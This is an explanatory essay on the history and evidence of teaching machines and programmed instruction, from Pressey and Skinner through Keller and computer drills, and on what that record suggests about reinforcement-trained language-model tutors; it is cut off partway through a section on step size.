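# What the failure of teaching machines and programmed instruction teaches about AI tutors trained by reinforcement learning

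## Teaching machines, programmed instruction and AI tutors: the background

A teaching machine is a device that presents material one item at a time, at the learner's own speed, takes a response to each item and shows whether the response is correct. Films and textbooks require no response, and learners who take an ordinary examination find out how they did only when the marked paper comes back. Programmed instruction is teaching material, on a machine or in a book, written as a planned sequence of small steps with a response and feedback at each. Psychologists and publishers developed it mainly between 1954 and 1970, hoping to give every pupil something close to a private tutor. Schools tried it widely and then largely dropped it.

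Since 2025, several research groups have pursued much the same hope with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They train a model to tutor by rewarding it for what students, usually simulated ones, can do after talking with it.

### Pressey's Automatic Teacher

Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, showed a prototype of his machine at the 1924 meeting of the American Psychological Association. He wanted to reduce the drudgery of marking. By the middle of the decade, according to Hack Education's *The Automatic Teacher* (2015), Pressey and his wife, Luella Cole, had more than a dozen standardised tests on the market, and teachers and clerks had to score them.

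Pressey's machine was about the size of a portable typewriter. A small window showed a question with four possible answers, and the student pressed one of four keys. Pressey's example asked which colony James Oglethorpe founded for the poor debtors of England: Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland or Georgia. In testing mode, any key brought up the next question and a counter at the back recorded the number of right answers, so the teacher only had to insert the question sheet and read the score. Raising a lever switched the machine to teaching mode, in which the question stayed in the window until the student pressed the correct key, and the counter recorded every attempt.

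Pressey thought the teaching mode was by far the more valuable. Students learned of a mistake at once, instead of waiting days for a corrected paper, and could not go on until they had found the right answer. An attachment could dispense a candy after a chosen number of correct responses. In 1927 Pressey described another machine for drill that dropped an item once the student had answered it correctly twice in a row, so later rounds contained only the items the student had not yet mastered.

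Few schools bought the Automatic Teacher. The W. M. Welch company, a Chicago maker of scientific instruments, shipped it in April 1930 at fifteen dollars, more than half what a year's schooling cost per pupil in the United States. Welch ended production with 69 of the first 250 machines still in stock, and in 1932 Pressey announced that he was giving up the work.

### Skinner's machine

B. F. Skinner, a Harvard psychologist known for training rats and pigeons, developed the machines that made the idea famous. On 11 November 1953, according to his elder daughter's recollections, cited in Molenda's *Programmed Instruction* (2008), he sat in on the fourth-grade arithmetic class of his younger daughter, Deborah. Audrey Watters describes the scene in *The Engineered Student*. The children were all working the same problems from the blackboard. Some finished early and squirmed while others were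 stuck, and the teacher collected the papers to return them the next day. Skinner thought this broke two rules of learning, because the pupils did not find out immediately whether they were right and they all had to move at the same pace.

Skinner based the rules on his notion of reinforcement, a consequence that makes the learner's preceding behaviour more likely. A pigeon that gets food after pecking a disk pecks it again. Skinner supposed that pupils would be reinforced by learning that they had answered correctly. In a talk at Pittsburgh in March 1954, he estimated that shaping a child's mathematical behaviour properly would take about 25,000 reinforcements. He later admitted that the figure was a guess, but his point was that no teacher with a full class could provide nearly that many.

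Skinner had built a first prototype within days of the visit. It was a wooden box in which the pupil set a two-digit answer with levers, and a light shone through a hole in the problem card if the answer was right. A later model had a knob that turned, and rang a bell, only for a correct answer. *Teaching Machines* (Skinner, 1958), published in *Science*, described the developed version for older students. It held a disk printed with thirty frames, each of which was one step of a program and consisted of a short statement and a question, followed by the answer. One frame at a time appeared in a window, with its answer covered. The student wrote a response on a strip of paper and lifted a lever, which moved the writing under a transparent cover and uncovered the correct answer. If the two matched, the student pushed the lever sideways, which punched a hole beside the response and kept that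 frame from appearing on the next turn of the disk. The student continued around the disk until no frames were left.

Skinner saw Pressey's machines as testing devices, useful after the student had learned the subject somewhere else, whereas his own were meant to teach new material from the beginning. The two also disagreed about multiple choice. Skinner wanted students to compose an answer, by writing it or by setting letters and figures with sliders, so that they had to recall it and not merely recognise it. He also objected that a good multiple-choice question needs plausible wrong answers, and that showing these to a learner strengthens the responses the teacher wants to avoid. Both arguments came from his theory of behaviour, not from a trial comparing the two formats. Not all their colleagues found the distinction obvious. In 1958 Edwin Boring, the editor of *Contemporary Psychology*,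 printed a note explaining that Pressey's students learned by trial, error and success, whereas Skinner was after "nothing but success". Boring then admitted in a letter to Pressey that he did not fully understand the difference.

Skinner designed his material so that students would always succeed. "Each step must be so small that it can always be taken," he wrote, while still bringing the student nearer to competence. Programs were therefore very long. He estimated that four grades of spelling might need 20,000 frames or more. If many students made mistakes on a frame, the frame was at fault and its writer had to revise it. Skinner found that revising a program once or twice, after a few dozen students had tried it, improved it greatly.

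Skinner's largest early trial was his own undergraduate course at Harvard. Nearly 200 students worked through about 1,400 frames in a room of ten machines, and half finished within fourteen and a half hours. On the whole, they liked it. Edutopia's *The Early History of Edtech* (2021), another excerpt from Watters's history, reports that 62 percent thought the machines made the course easier to understand. But Skinner did not examine the students on the programmed material, so the trial showed that undergraduates would work willingly at a machine, but not how much they learned from it.

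A few months after meeting Skinner in the autumn of 1954, Pressey wrote to urge him to do more experiments before manufacturing any machines. He reported that students had learned very fast in successive runs through his own device. But when he tested them a week later on some of the same material in a slightly different context, they remembered little, and when he also reworded the questions, they remembered almost nothing. Retention seemed worthwhile only where the device was part of a whole system of instruction. The letter, which Watters reprints, contains no figures, but Pressey had no motive to disparage his own invention.

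### Frames, and programs in books

Skinner insisted that the machine did not teach. It put the student in touch with the person who had written the material, and he thought the effect was surprisingly like that of a private tutor. Susan Meyer Markle, a member of his Harvard group who worked out many of the conventions of programmed instruction, wrote that each student was now to have a tutor "encased in a small box". The writer had to put most of that tutor's skill into the frames.

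Program writers relied mainly on the prompt, a cue that makes the right answer likely. In Skinner's frames for teaching the spelling of "manufacture", the pupil first copies the whole word, then picks out the part that it shares with "factory" and the part that it shares with "manual". In the next two frames, the pupil fills in missing letters, and in the last, the pupil writes the whole word to complete a sentence. Each frame gives a little less help than the one before, a practice that program writers called fading.

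Skinner's kind of program was linear, meaning that every student saw the same frames in the same order. A linear program might introduce the mean of a set of numbers like this, with the right-hand column covered until the student has written an answer.

| Frame | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three children have 2, 4 and 6 marbles. They put them all in one pile. The pile holds 2 + 4 + 6 = ____ marbles. | 12 |
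| 2 | The three children share the 12 marbles equally. Each child gets 12 ÷ 3 = ____ marbles. | 4 |
| 3 | The name for an equal share of this kind is the *mean*. The mean of 2, 4 and 6 is ____. | 4 |
| 4 | To find a mean, first add the numbers. The sum of 1, 3 and 11 is ____. | 15 |
| 5 | Then divide by how many numbers there are. The mean of 1, 3 and 11 is 15 ÷ ____ = 5. | 3 |
| 6 | The numbers 5 and 9 add up to 14. There are two numbers, so their m____ is 7. | mean |
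| 7 | The mean of 3, 4, 6 and 11 is ____. | 6 |

The first two frames need only arithmetic the pupil already knows. In frame 6 the pupil must supply the new word but is given its first letter, and in frame 7 there is no hint. A pupil can fill the blank in frame 3 by repeating the answer to frame 2, without understanding what a mean is. Writers of programs had to watch for this flaw constantly.

Skinner held that such material needed a machine because neighbouring frames are so alike that one gives away the answer to the next, and a workbook leaves them all in view. Within a few years, Molenda writes, developers had dropped the machines. They printed the frames in books, put each answer lower on the page or overleaf, and relied on students not to peek. *English 2600*, a linear grammar course by Joseph Blumenthal, was one of the books for schools. Other books used Norman Crowder's branching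 design, in which a wrong choice led the reader to a page of extra help.

The change of medium seems to have done little harm. *Arithmetic drills and review on a computer based teletype* (1966) summarizes most of the studies then available as showing that students using well-written programmed material, in a text or on a machine, mastered some subjects as well as a regular class did and in somewhat less time. That article was about the next medium, a typewriter-like terminal connected to a computer. However, the number of new programmed titles began to fall after 1966.

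### Why a language model answers and does not teach

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers set the weights by running the model over an enormous quantity of writing and repeatedly adjusting them so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability.

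After this process, a model can continue any text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers train it further in a stage called post-training. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, they increasingly look to this stage to improve what models can do. In one common form, people compare replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the weights to make similar replies more likely. Someone who asks for the solution to an equation will usually prefer the reply that contains it.

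That habit is a poor one in a tutor, and *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) traces it to two causes. The text on which models train is full of questions followed directly by answers. And when people or programs score replies one at a time for immediate helpfulness, a reply that holds something back scores badly, even if it would have helped the student several turns later. The learning scientists Koedinger and Aleven coined the term "assistance dilemma" for a problem every tutor has, which is how to give enough help that the student doesn't flounder without doing the work for them. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the habit to training, in this case training that centres on solving problems. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) adds that models tuned for general helpfulness often fail to diagnose what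 the student has misunderstood, a fault that is easier to overlook.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured how often AI tutors tell students the solution. Each model tutored a simulated student, played by a smaller language model, on 500 mathematics problems, and another model judged whether the tutor had revealed the solution. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 35 percent of conversations and DeepSeek V3 in 47 percent. In the Qwen2.5 family, the more capable model revealed the solution more often, with a rate of 61 percent for a version with 72 billion weights and 29 percent for one with 7 billion. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a single model judged the conversations, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

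The obvious remedy is to instruct the model to guide students rather than tell them the answer. This helps, but Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that such instructions are tedious to write and that the results are sensitive to small changes. Macina and colleagues add that no instruction can settle in advance every judgement a teacher makes. Another remedy is to train the model on records of good tutoring, but the model then tends to lose some of its ability to solve problems. Google combined written instructions with training. It expected educational companies to keep steering models with written instructions, and *LearnLM* (2024) describes how the company used people's preferences between replies to make its model follow teaching instructions more faithfully.

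### Reinforcement learning and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by making actions that earn a higher numerical reward more frequent. The machine tries many kinds of actions without being shown the correct one, and a scoring rule assigns a number to the outcome. The score may come long after the action that earned it, as in a board game whose result is known only at the end. The method is as old as programmed instruction. In 1959, a year after Skinner's article in *Science*, Arthur Samuel published his work on a checkers program that improved through play.

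In the version of reinforcement learning that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues built for tutoring, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the tutor's next utterance. The policy is the rule that gives each possible utterance a probability, based on that conversation. The language model's weights determine the policy, so changing the weights changes it. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, and it stands in for what the designers want. The program computes it once, when the conversation is over, from the share of attempts in which the simulated student now solves the problem and from other models' judgments of how the tutor behaved. Training then makes the utterances in better-scoring conversations more probable.

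Because the score is given for the whole conversation, a question that looks unhelpful when the tutor asks it can still raise the score if it helps ten turns later. But the training then depends on how well the score reflects learning. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes the usual setup in this work as a dialogue about a single problem, usually capped at 16 to 20 turns, with a reward that combines the simulated student's gains and hand-picked signs of good teaching, such as withholding the answer. As Macina and colleagues say of their own system, a tutor that succeeds with a simulated student may not succeed with a human one.

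A reinforcement-tuned tutor is a language model whose tutoring behaviour comes from such training, or from training on preferences between replies. The name can be confusing because "reinforcement" has two meanings. In Skinner's psychology, it acts on the student: a child sees that an answer was right and becomes likelier to answer that way again. In reinforcement learning, it acts on the tutor, whose behaviour is shaped by a numerical reward that no student ever sees. In the system of Macina and colleagues, the simulated student does not change, because its weights are frozen throughout. Both uses of the word derive from Edward Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that behaviour with satisfying consequences tends to recur. Pressey also drew on this principle to explain why his machine worked. Despite the shared origin, a finding about how praise affects pupils is not by itself evidence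 about how rewards affect a model's policy.

Skinner's programs were fixed texts written by people, and real children and undergraduates worked through them. A tutor tuned by reinforcement learning writes a new reply each time, and most such tutors have trained only against other computer programs. The learner's role has changed much less, since learners still sit in front of a device, answer one question after another and get immediate feedback. What can a movement that had faded by about 1970 show about tutors that researchers have trained since 2025?

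## In what sense programmed instruction failed

People who call programmed instruction a failure may mean that students did not learn from it, that they learned no more than in ordinary lessons, that schools stopped using it, or that it fell short of its promoters' promises. Each claim has a different lesson for people building AI tutors, and some claims have much better support than others.

### Whether students learned

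Students did learn from programs. Wilbur Schramm, a communication researcher at Stanford University, reviewed more than 150 studies in 1964 and concluded that there was "no doubt" that they did, according to *Learning from Programmed Instruction* (McDonald, Yanchar and Osguthorpe, 2005).

In at least one case the learning lasted. T. H. Ashford tested students three years after a programmed course in the fundamentals of music theory, and they remembered more than students who had taken ordinary classes. Pressey had earlier found that students who used his own machine forgot most of the material within a week.

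Buyers could also demand proof that a program worked. The United States Air Force, for example, required that at least 90 percent of the intended students achieve 90 percent of a program's objectives. According to Molenda, this "90/90 criterion" became the standard benchmark, so writers had to test and revise their programs during development. But a program could meet the criterion and still be a poor use of a student's time, because the criterion did not compare it with other ways of teaching the same objectives.

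### Programs against ordinary lessons

Most of the studies in Schramm's review did not compare a program with ordinary classroom teaching. Many varied something inside a program, such as the length of the steps. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Instructional Media*, a survey that also covered radio, television and computers, Jamison, Suppes and Wells (1973) found 36 studies in his review that made this comparison. They listed his count alongside those of two other reviewers, Silberman (1962) and Lange (1972).

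| Reviewer | Comparisons | Program better | No significant difference | Ordinary teaching better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silberman | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Schramm | 36 | 17 | 18 | 1 |
| Lange | 112 | 41% | 49% | 10% |

Lange counted some of the same experiments as Schramm, so the rows cannot be added together. "No significant difference" means that chance could explain the gap between the two groups, not that they did equally well. If programs and lessons had been equally effective, chance would have produced about as many significant results for one side as for the other, rather than 17 to 1.

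Students using programs also tended to finish sooner, as they did in all 15 of Silberman's experiments and eight of Schramm's comparisons. Jamison and colleagues concluded that programmed instruction was generally as effective as ordinary teaching and might save students time.

Counts of this kind do not show how large the advantage was. Researchers measure that with the effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation on an examination is 12 points and one class averages 3 points more than another, the effect size is 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 standard deviations (SD). An average student in the higher-scoring class then scores higher than about 60 percent of the other class, instead of 50 percent. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is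 medium and 0.8 is large.

James Kulik's group at the University of Michigan carried out a series of meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies, on new teaching methods. *Effectiveness of Computer-Based College Teaching* (Kulik, Kulik and Cohen, 1980) combined 54 comparisons of examination results. Computer-based classes averaged 60.6 percent and conventional classes 57.6 percent, and the average effect size was 0.25 SD. The computer-based classes did better in 37 of the 54 comparisons, but only 14 differences were statistically significant. Small studies easily miss an effect of this size. With 25 students in each class, it would produce a significant result only about one time in seven. The many findings of "no significant difference" in the table are therefore compatible with a small real advantage for programs.

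A 1980 meta-analysis by Kulik, Cohen and Ebeling covered just under 60 studies of programmed instruction in higher education and found an advantage of about the same size, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. In 1982 Kulik, Schwalb and Kulik pooled about 50 studies in secondary schools and found an average effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect that size would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. *Individualized Systems of Instruction in Secondary Schools* (1983), also from Michigan, pooled 51 studies of individualized teaching systems. It too found only a small effect on achievement, and no significant effect on self-esteem, critical thinking or attitudes to the subject.

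The claim that students learned no more than in ordinary lessons is therefore nearly right for secondary schools. In colleges they learned slightly more.

Accounts differ on whether the results got better or worse with time. McDonald and colleagues write that fewer studies found programs superior as the 1960s went on. Kulik and colleagues report that, in their analysis of college programs, more recent studies were more favourable. Weatherly (2015) also sees improvement in the meta-analyses of 1980 and 1982 and credits better programming techniques. The evidence for improvement is stronger, because Kulik's group calculated the relation between date and effect size, whereas McDonald and colleagues give a general impression of the literature.

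### Why the comparisons are hard to read

Even a small average advantage is hard to interpret, because researchers rarely specified how the comparison group was taught. "Conventional instruction" could mean a good teacher or a bad one, and any amount of time spent on the subject. Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who ran one of the first large projects in computer-assisted instruction, ran into this problem in an early evaluation with Mona Morningstar. In 1966–67 they gave pupils in California about ten minutes a day of arithmetic drill on terminals connected to a computer at Stanford. In one pair of schools, the fourth graders with the computer gained 0.9 of a school year on a standard test, while those without it gained 1.4. Among the fifth graders, the gains were 0.7 and 1.7. At the end of the year, Suppes and Morningstar learned that teachers and administrators in the comparison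 school had added 25 minutes a day of classroom arithmetic in just those two grades. Enough extra teaching could outdo the computer, though it took more time and effort.

Programs varied in quality as much as lessons did. In the late 1960s Attiyeh, Bach and Lumsden ran one of the largest trials of programmed instruction, with more than 4,000 introductory economics students at 48 colleges and universities. One group read a programmed text instead of attending lectures for about the first three weeks of term, a second group read one alongside the regular course, and a control group took only the regular course. The trial used two separately written programmed texts, and one was clearly better than the other.

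Students who used the better text and skipped the lectures scored slightly below the control group, a difference that chance could explain, and saved a great deal of time. Those who used it in addition to the regular course scored significantly higher than the control group. The poorer text, used as a supplement, lowered students' scores. A trial with only one text could have shown programmed instruction to be useful or harmful, depending on which one the researchers picked.

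The people who prepared the new materials usually worked harder on them than anyone had worked on the ordinary lessons. Molenda lists this among the reasons why programs did well in comparisons, along with the careful process of stating objectives, testing and revising. The computer studies show how much such differences can matter. The average effect was 0.51 SD when different teachers taught the computer-based and conventional sections of a course, but 0.13 when the same teacher taught both. Perhaps the teachers who volunteered for the new method were better or more enthusiastic. Kulik and colleagues suggest instead that preparing objectives and materials for the new course also improved a teacher's conventional lessons, so the same-teacher comparison understated the benefit. The data do not separate these explanations, and both may be true.

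Many trials were also short. Doty and Doty, for example, gave college students two weeks to finish a program of 1,507 frames on physiological psychology. Over such a period, novelty alone may keep students interested. Edward Zoll reviewed 35 studies of programmed mathematics, ten of which included questionnaires on students' attitudes. Students were mostly favourable, but three studies found that their interest declined with time. Kulik and colleagues looked for a novelty effect on achievement in the college computer studies and found almost none. Students gained about as much in courses that used computers for a full semester as in those that used them for a week or two. Pupils in schools, who had not chosen their courses, may have lost interest sooner.

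Finally, results from single experiments vary so widely that a determined reader could find support for almost any view. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Individualised instruction* (2021), an evidence summary from an English charity, lists 198 studies of teaching that gives each learner different tasks. They include several small programmed-instruction experiments from the 1960s, one with an effect of 8.4 SD. An effect that large is far beyond what ordinary teaching reforms achieve, and would mean that the two groups' scores barely overlapped. It probably comes from a very small trial whose test closely matched the program. Pooling the studies, the charity estimates that individualised teaching of all kinds adds four months of progress, but it calls the evidence limited.

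### Clark's argument that the method matters, not the medium

In 1983 Richard Clark, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, used the results of such comparisons to criticize the practice of comparing media. He argued that a medium such as a book, a television or a computer only delivers teaching, as a truck delivers groceries without changing their nutritional value. In his view, students learn because of the method, such as practice with feedback, and different media can use the same method. So if a class with computers does better, its teachers must also have changed the method or the content, or put more work into preparation.

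The drop from 0.51 to 0.13 SD when one teacher handled both classes is what we would expect if Clark is right. We would also expect students to learn about as much as before when publishers moved the frames from machines to books, and they seem to have done so. Jamison and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which Stickell examined 250 comparisons of televised and ordinary teaching. He accepted only ten as fully sound in their controls and statistics, and none of the ten found a significant difference.

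Robert Kozma, another researcher in educational technology, replied in the early 1990s that method and medium cannot be separated so neatly, because some methods are possible only in a medium with the right capabilities. A printed page, for example, cannot run a simulation that the student can alter. Ten years before Clark wrote, Jamison and colleagues had made a related point about the trials themselves. An experimenter who wants a strictly controlled comparison makes the televised lesson as much like the live lesson as possible, and should then expect to find no difference. Such a trial shows how well the new medium imitates a classroom, but little about what the medium could do that a classroom cannot.

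Programmed instruction is still relevant to AI tutors if Clark's argument is right. Small steps, written answers and immediate feedback were a method, whatever device presented them, and the comparisons with ordinary lessons tested that method. Unlike a printed frame, a language model can reply to a mistake that no writer foresaw. Clark could say that human tutors have always done this and that the model merely delivers the same method. Kozma could answer that schools cannot afford to provide it to every pupil in any other way. Either way, a trial that reports only that "AI" beat "no AI" leaves out the most useful information, which is what the tutor did with the students.

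### The descendants that did better

Several later methods kept part of Skinner's design and dropped other parts, and some of them had much better results.

Fred Keller, a psychologist and friend of Skinner's, devised the Personalized System of Instruction in 1963 for an introductory course at a new university in Brasília. He and his collaborators based it partly on Skinner's programmed course at Harvard. Keller divided the course into units the size of a textbook chapter, far larger than a frame. Students studied each unit at their own pace and then took a test. A proctor marked it immediately, went over the mistakes and coached the student where necessary, so that nobody built on a chapter they had not understood. Athabasca University's *Personalized System of Instruction (PSI)* lists more than a dozen college subjects taught this way, from physics to philosophy.

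Keller's method raised scores on college examinations by about 0.49 SD, roughly twice the effect of programmed instruction and enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. Molenda calls it the most powerful teaching innovation evaluated up to that time. But the 1983 meta-analysis of individualized systems in secondary schools found results strikingly different from those in colleges. One plausible reason is that self-paced study requires students to keep working without a teacher's constant direction, and college students have had more practice at that.

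Keller's rule that students must pass one unit before starting the next is also the central idea of mastery learning. Its advocates mostly kept the class and its teacher, and added tests and extra help for students who had fallen short. Jamison and colleagues cite a 1972 survey by Peterson of 21 studies, some of which included several experiments. Students in mastery courses did better in 24 experiments, and there was no difference in four. The measures were course grades and tests given at the end, and students working to master particular units have an advantage on tests that cover those units.

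A famous claim about private tutoring also rests partly on mastery learning. In 1984 Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, reported that tutored students scored two standard deviations above students in ordinary classes, and people who work on automated tutors have cited the figure ever since. Kulik and Fletcher point out that the tutored students in those experiments also had special mastery-learning materials and procedures, so neither experimenter tested tutoring alone. An earlier meta-analysis of ordinary school tutoring programmes, by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik, found an average gain of 0.40 standard deviations.

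Direct Instruction, which Siegfried Engelmann developed in the 1960s, teaches children in groups instead of having them work alone. Engelmann, an advertising executive with a degree in philosophy, did not derive his method from Skinner's, although the two have much in common. A teacher follows a script at a fast pace, the children answer aloud together, and the teacher praises or corrects them at once. The developers test the lessons on children and revise them repeatedly, as the writers of good programs did. Molenda reports that in a large comparison of twenty teaching models for disadvantaged children, Direct Instruction was the most effective for basic skills, cognitive skills and self-concept. The whole group moves at the same pace, though, which was one of the two faults Skinner had found in his daughter's class.

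Programmed tutoring replaced the machine with a person. Douglas Ellson, a psychologist at Indiana University, began developing it in 1960 after studying the weaknesses of programmed instruction. The tutor followed a fixed procedure, watching the learner work and giving hints when the learner got stuck. The tutor also offered praise or sympathy, whereas Skinner's machine had offered only the correct answer. Ellson kept the cost down by using other pupils as tutors. Comparison studies were favourable, and the tutors gained even more than the children they taught.

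Computers took over the more mechanical side of Skinner's plan. In 1967–68, Mississippi schools used the same programme of short daily arithmetic drill that Suppes and Morningstar had tried in California. Pupils with computers gained more than the comparison pupils in all six grades. First graders gained 1.14 school years against 0.26, and sixth graders 1.72 against 1.13. The groups did not always start at the same level, and Suppes was an author of both the evaluation and the survey that cites it. Another of his studies, of 312 deaf pupils, gives stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the number of sessions at random. Each additional ten sessions raised arithmetic scores by about 0.08 of a school year, or roughly 0.6 of a year for the most intensively drilled group, which averaged 76 sessions.

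These drills supplemented ordinary lessons. The New York schools tried less drill, telephoning children at home, most of them up to three times a week, for five minutes of spoken arithmetic, and found no significant difference in any grade. When computers replaced college teaching, the gains were modest, but in the eight studies that measured time, students needed about 2.25 hours of instruction a week instead of 3.5.

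The US National Science Foundation put more than 14 million dollars into two larger college systems, PLATO and TICCIT. The Educational Testing Service evaluated both in community colleges and found that PLATO had no significant effect on achievement, while students with TICCIT learned more but were more likely to drop out. Kulik and colleagues counted each report equally in their average of 0.25 SD. They acknowledge that if they had weighted the reports by number of students, these two evaluations would have counted for as much as all the others combined.

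In all the successful descendants of programmed instruction, students answered often and soon learned whether they were right. Most of these methods also tested students and acted on the results before going on. They differed in other ways. Keller abandoned tiny steps, Engelmann abandoned individual pace, and the computer drills had no human helper but added practice time. Comparisons between whole methods cannot show which features made them successful, so researchers needed experiments on single features, such as step size and the timing of feedback.

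### Abandonment and broken promises

Schools stopped using programmed instruction, but this does not show that it taught badly. The number of new titles fell after 1966, yet in Kulik's college data the later studies were more favourable to programs than the earlier ones. Something other than the learning results must have driven much of the decline. So evidence that a reinforcement-tuned tutor teaches well would not be evidence that schools will keep it.

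The promoters had promised far more than a small advantage. McDonald and colleagues quote one who credited programmed instruction with the "ability to guarantee high achievement". The economics trial disproved Schramm's 1962 claim that "even a bad program is a pretty good teacher", since a bad program left students worse off than if they had never seen it. Programs also did not guarantee success for every kind of student. More able students tended to gain more from them in speed and test scores, although Jamison and colleagues remark that the same would be true of almost any form of teaching.

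Skinner had hoped to give each student something like a private tutor, but programmed instruction fell well short of tutoring. Ordinary tutoring programmes raised scores by an average of 0.40 SD, compared with about 0.25 for programmed instruction in colleges and less than 0.1 in secondary schools. The studies differ in their students and tests, so the gap is only approximate, but the secondary-school gain is so small that there is little doubt tutoring did better.

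The other large promise was that programs would change schools. Schools in Denver and on Long Island tried them on a large scale in the early 1960s. According to Molenda, the materials worked, but they could not make much difference to a school's results or efficiency unless the school also reorganised its classes and routines, which schools resisted. For example, finishing a course early saves no time if the timetable gives the pupil nothing else to do.

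On this evidence, programmed instruction failed mainly by its promoters' own standard. Students usually learned about as well from it as from ordinary lessons, and often faster, but it was not the private tutor for every pupil that Skinner had hoped to build.

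## Reinforcement of the student: what the experiments found

Skinner's design combined small steps, a fixed order, answers that students composed themselves and immediate confirmation. During the 1960s psychologists tested these features one at a time, typically by randomly assigning students to versions of a program that differed in only one of them and giving everyone the same test at the end. Because the researchers knew exactly what each group had studied, these trials avoided the main weakness of comparisons with ordinary lessons.

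### Skinner's argument

Skinner called behaviour that acts on the surroundings, such as a rat pressing a lever, an operant. He called the strengthening of an operant by its consequences operant reinforcement. In *Programmed Learning*, Drekmann explained the idea to company trainers using the example of a dog whose owner wants it to fetch a ball out of the water. The dog happens to run and pick up a stick, the owner gives it a treat right away, and the dog tries again. The owner can then give treats only for actions that come closer and closer to fetching the ball, which Skinner called shaping. Whether something is a reinforcer depends only on its effect. If the dog eats the treat but fetches no more often than before, the treat did not reinforce fetching.

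Skinner's case for teaching machines started from the claim that learning is a change in behaviour. To teach, he wrote in 1958, is to induce students to behave in new ways on the right occasions. On this view, knowing that seven nines are 63 means giving that answer when asked. Skinner wanted no explanation in terms of the mind, and in *From Behaviorism to Teaching Machines to Enjoying Old Age* (1989) he recalled that his first book had already accounted for the behaviour of laboratory rats without reference to mental or neurological events. McDonald and colleagues report that other writers extended this view to creativity, ethics and self-control, and attributed a child's inability to read to a lack of the right reinforcement.

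Most of Skinner's evidence that consequences shape behaviour came from animals, but he believed the results held "surprisingly well for human subjects".

He then assumed that seeing a right answer confirmed is one of these consequences. This does not follow from the other two claims. Skinner's findings about pigeons could all be true, and a ten-year-old might still not enjoy reading hundreds of times a week that an answer is right.

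These claims led to his rule that steps must be small enough for students to succeed almost every time. A wrong answer earns no reinforcement, and giving one may make the student more likely to repeat it. Program writers commonly aimed for fewer than one wrong answer in ten.

He expected teachers to object that such material was too easy. He replied that teachers use difficulty to keep students anxious and therefore attentive, whereas a machine holds their attention by other means. Students who finish hard courses may be better thinkers, he said, but perhaps only because the weaker students have dropped out. He knew of no evidence that people forget sooner what they have learned easily, and he thought that if they did, an equally painless review would solve the problem. He conceded that students might come to depend on the machine, so the last part of a program had to wean them from its help.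 He left these matters to further research.

### Written and silent answers

A student has to make a response before anything can reinforce it, so Skinner's machines required students to compose an answer to every frame. In 1962, John Krumboltz and Ronald Weisman tested this requirement by letting some students merely think of the answer. On a test straight after the program, students who had written their answers did about as well as those who had answered in their heads, but two weeks later the students who had written remembered more. Gordon reviewed these experiments at length in a 1965 doctoral thesis, *Interacting Effects of Varying Step Size and Feedback in Programed Instruction*, and mentioned no other study in which writing had improved retention.

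Some psychologists suspected that writing answers helped weaker students and only slowed down stronger ones, in which case the two effects could cancel out in an average. *Effect on Achievement of Written Responses to Programmed Learning Material for Students* reports two experiments from 1964 that tested this idea, each with a different program. Ability made a large difference to the scores, but writing did not help one kind of student more than another in either experiment. The only significant difference between writing and silent answering favoured silent answering.

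*Lets Take The Mystery Out of PI*, an article for company trainers, reports that most later experiments also found no difference. In some, the silent students learned more for the time they spent. The article's explanation is that when steps are very small and errors very rare, a student who reads a frame already has the answer in mind, so writing it down adds little.

Producing an answer may matter more when the skill being taught is producing it. In one experiment on phonetic symbols, people who had practised aloud remembered more on a spoken test than people who had practised silently. Spelling, Skinner's favourite example, also requires students to produce the answer. For most school subjects, though, the benefit of writing answers seems to be small, and Krumboltz and Weisman's result suggests that researchers who test only on the same day may miss it.

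### Confirmation of right answers

The experiments on confirmation matter more for Skinner's theory than those on writing, because confirmation was supposed to be the reinforcement. If it was, students who never saw the answers should have learned much less. Gordon lists three teams that compared programs with and without the correct answer after each frame: Smith and Moore, Feldhusen and Birt, and Hough and Revsin. None found a significant difference.

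Other experimenters varied how often the answer appeared. They had reason to expect that less frequent confirmation might work better, because laboratory pigeons fed after only some of their pecks keep pecking longer once the food stops than pigeons fed after every peck. In separate 1962 studies, Krumboltz and Weisman and Lambert confirmed students' answers on different schedules and found no difference in learning. Lublin (1965), who also measured students' scholastic aptitude and need for autonomy, likewise found no advantage in confirming every answer in a programmed course. McDonald and colleagues count Lublin's study among those that showed operant conditioning to matter less to students' success than its advocates had believed.

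Small trials easily miss small effects, as the comparisons with ordinary lessons showed. But nearly all the significant results in those comparisons favoured the programs. The experiments on confirmation and on written answers show no such pattern, so any overall benefit from either was probably slight.

Hough and Revsin suggested that students who already know they are right reinforce themselves, which makes the printed confirmation redundant. Robert Glaser, a psychologist who had watched students work through programs, noticed that they often ignored the answers and sometimes had to be forced by an experimenter to look. If a student gets 95 of 100 frames right and expected to get them right, the student learns something new from the printed answer only five times. Skinner's demand for nearly perfect success therefore removed most of the occasions on which his feedback could have taught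 students something.

### The size of the steps

Skinner's rule about small steps is harder to test, because researchers could not agree on how to measure the size of a step. Some counted the words in a frame. Most used the share of students who got the frame wrong, but that number depends on the students as much as on the frame. Gotkin, who wrote programs for seventh graders three years behind in reading, found that they could not use the grammatical prompts or the feedback, so a frame that was a tiny step for their classmates was a very large one for them.

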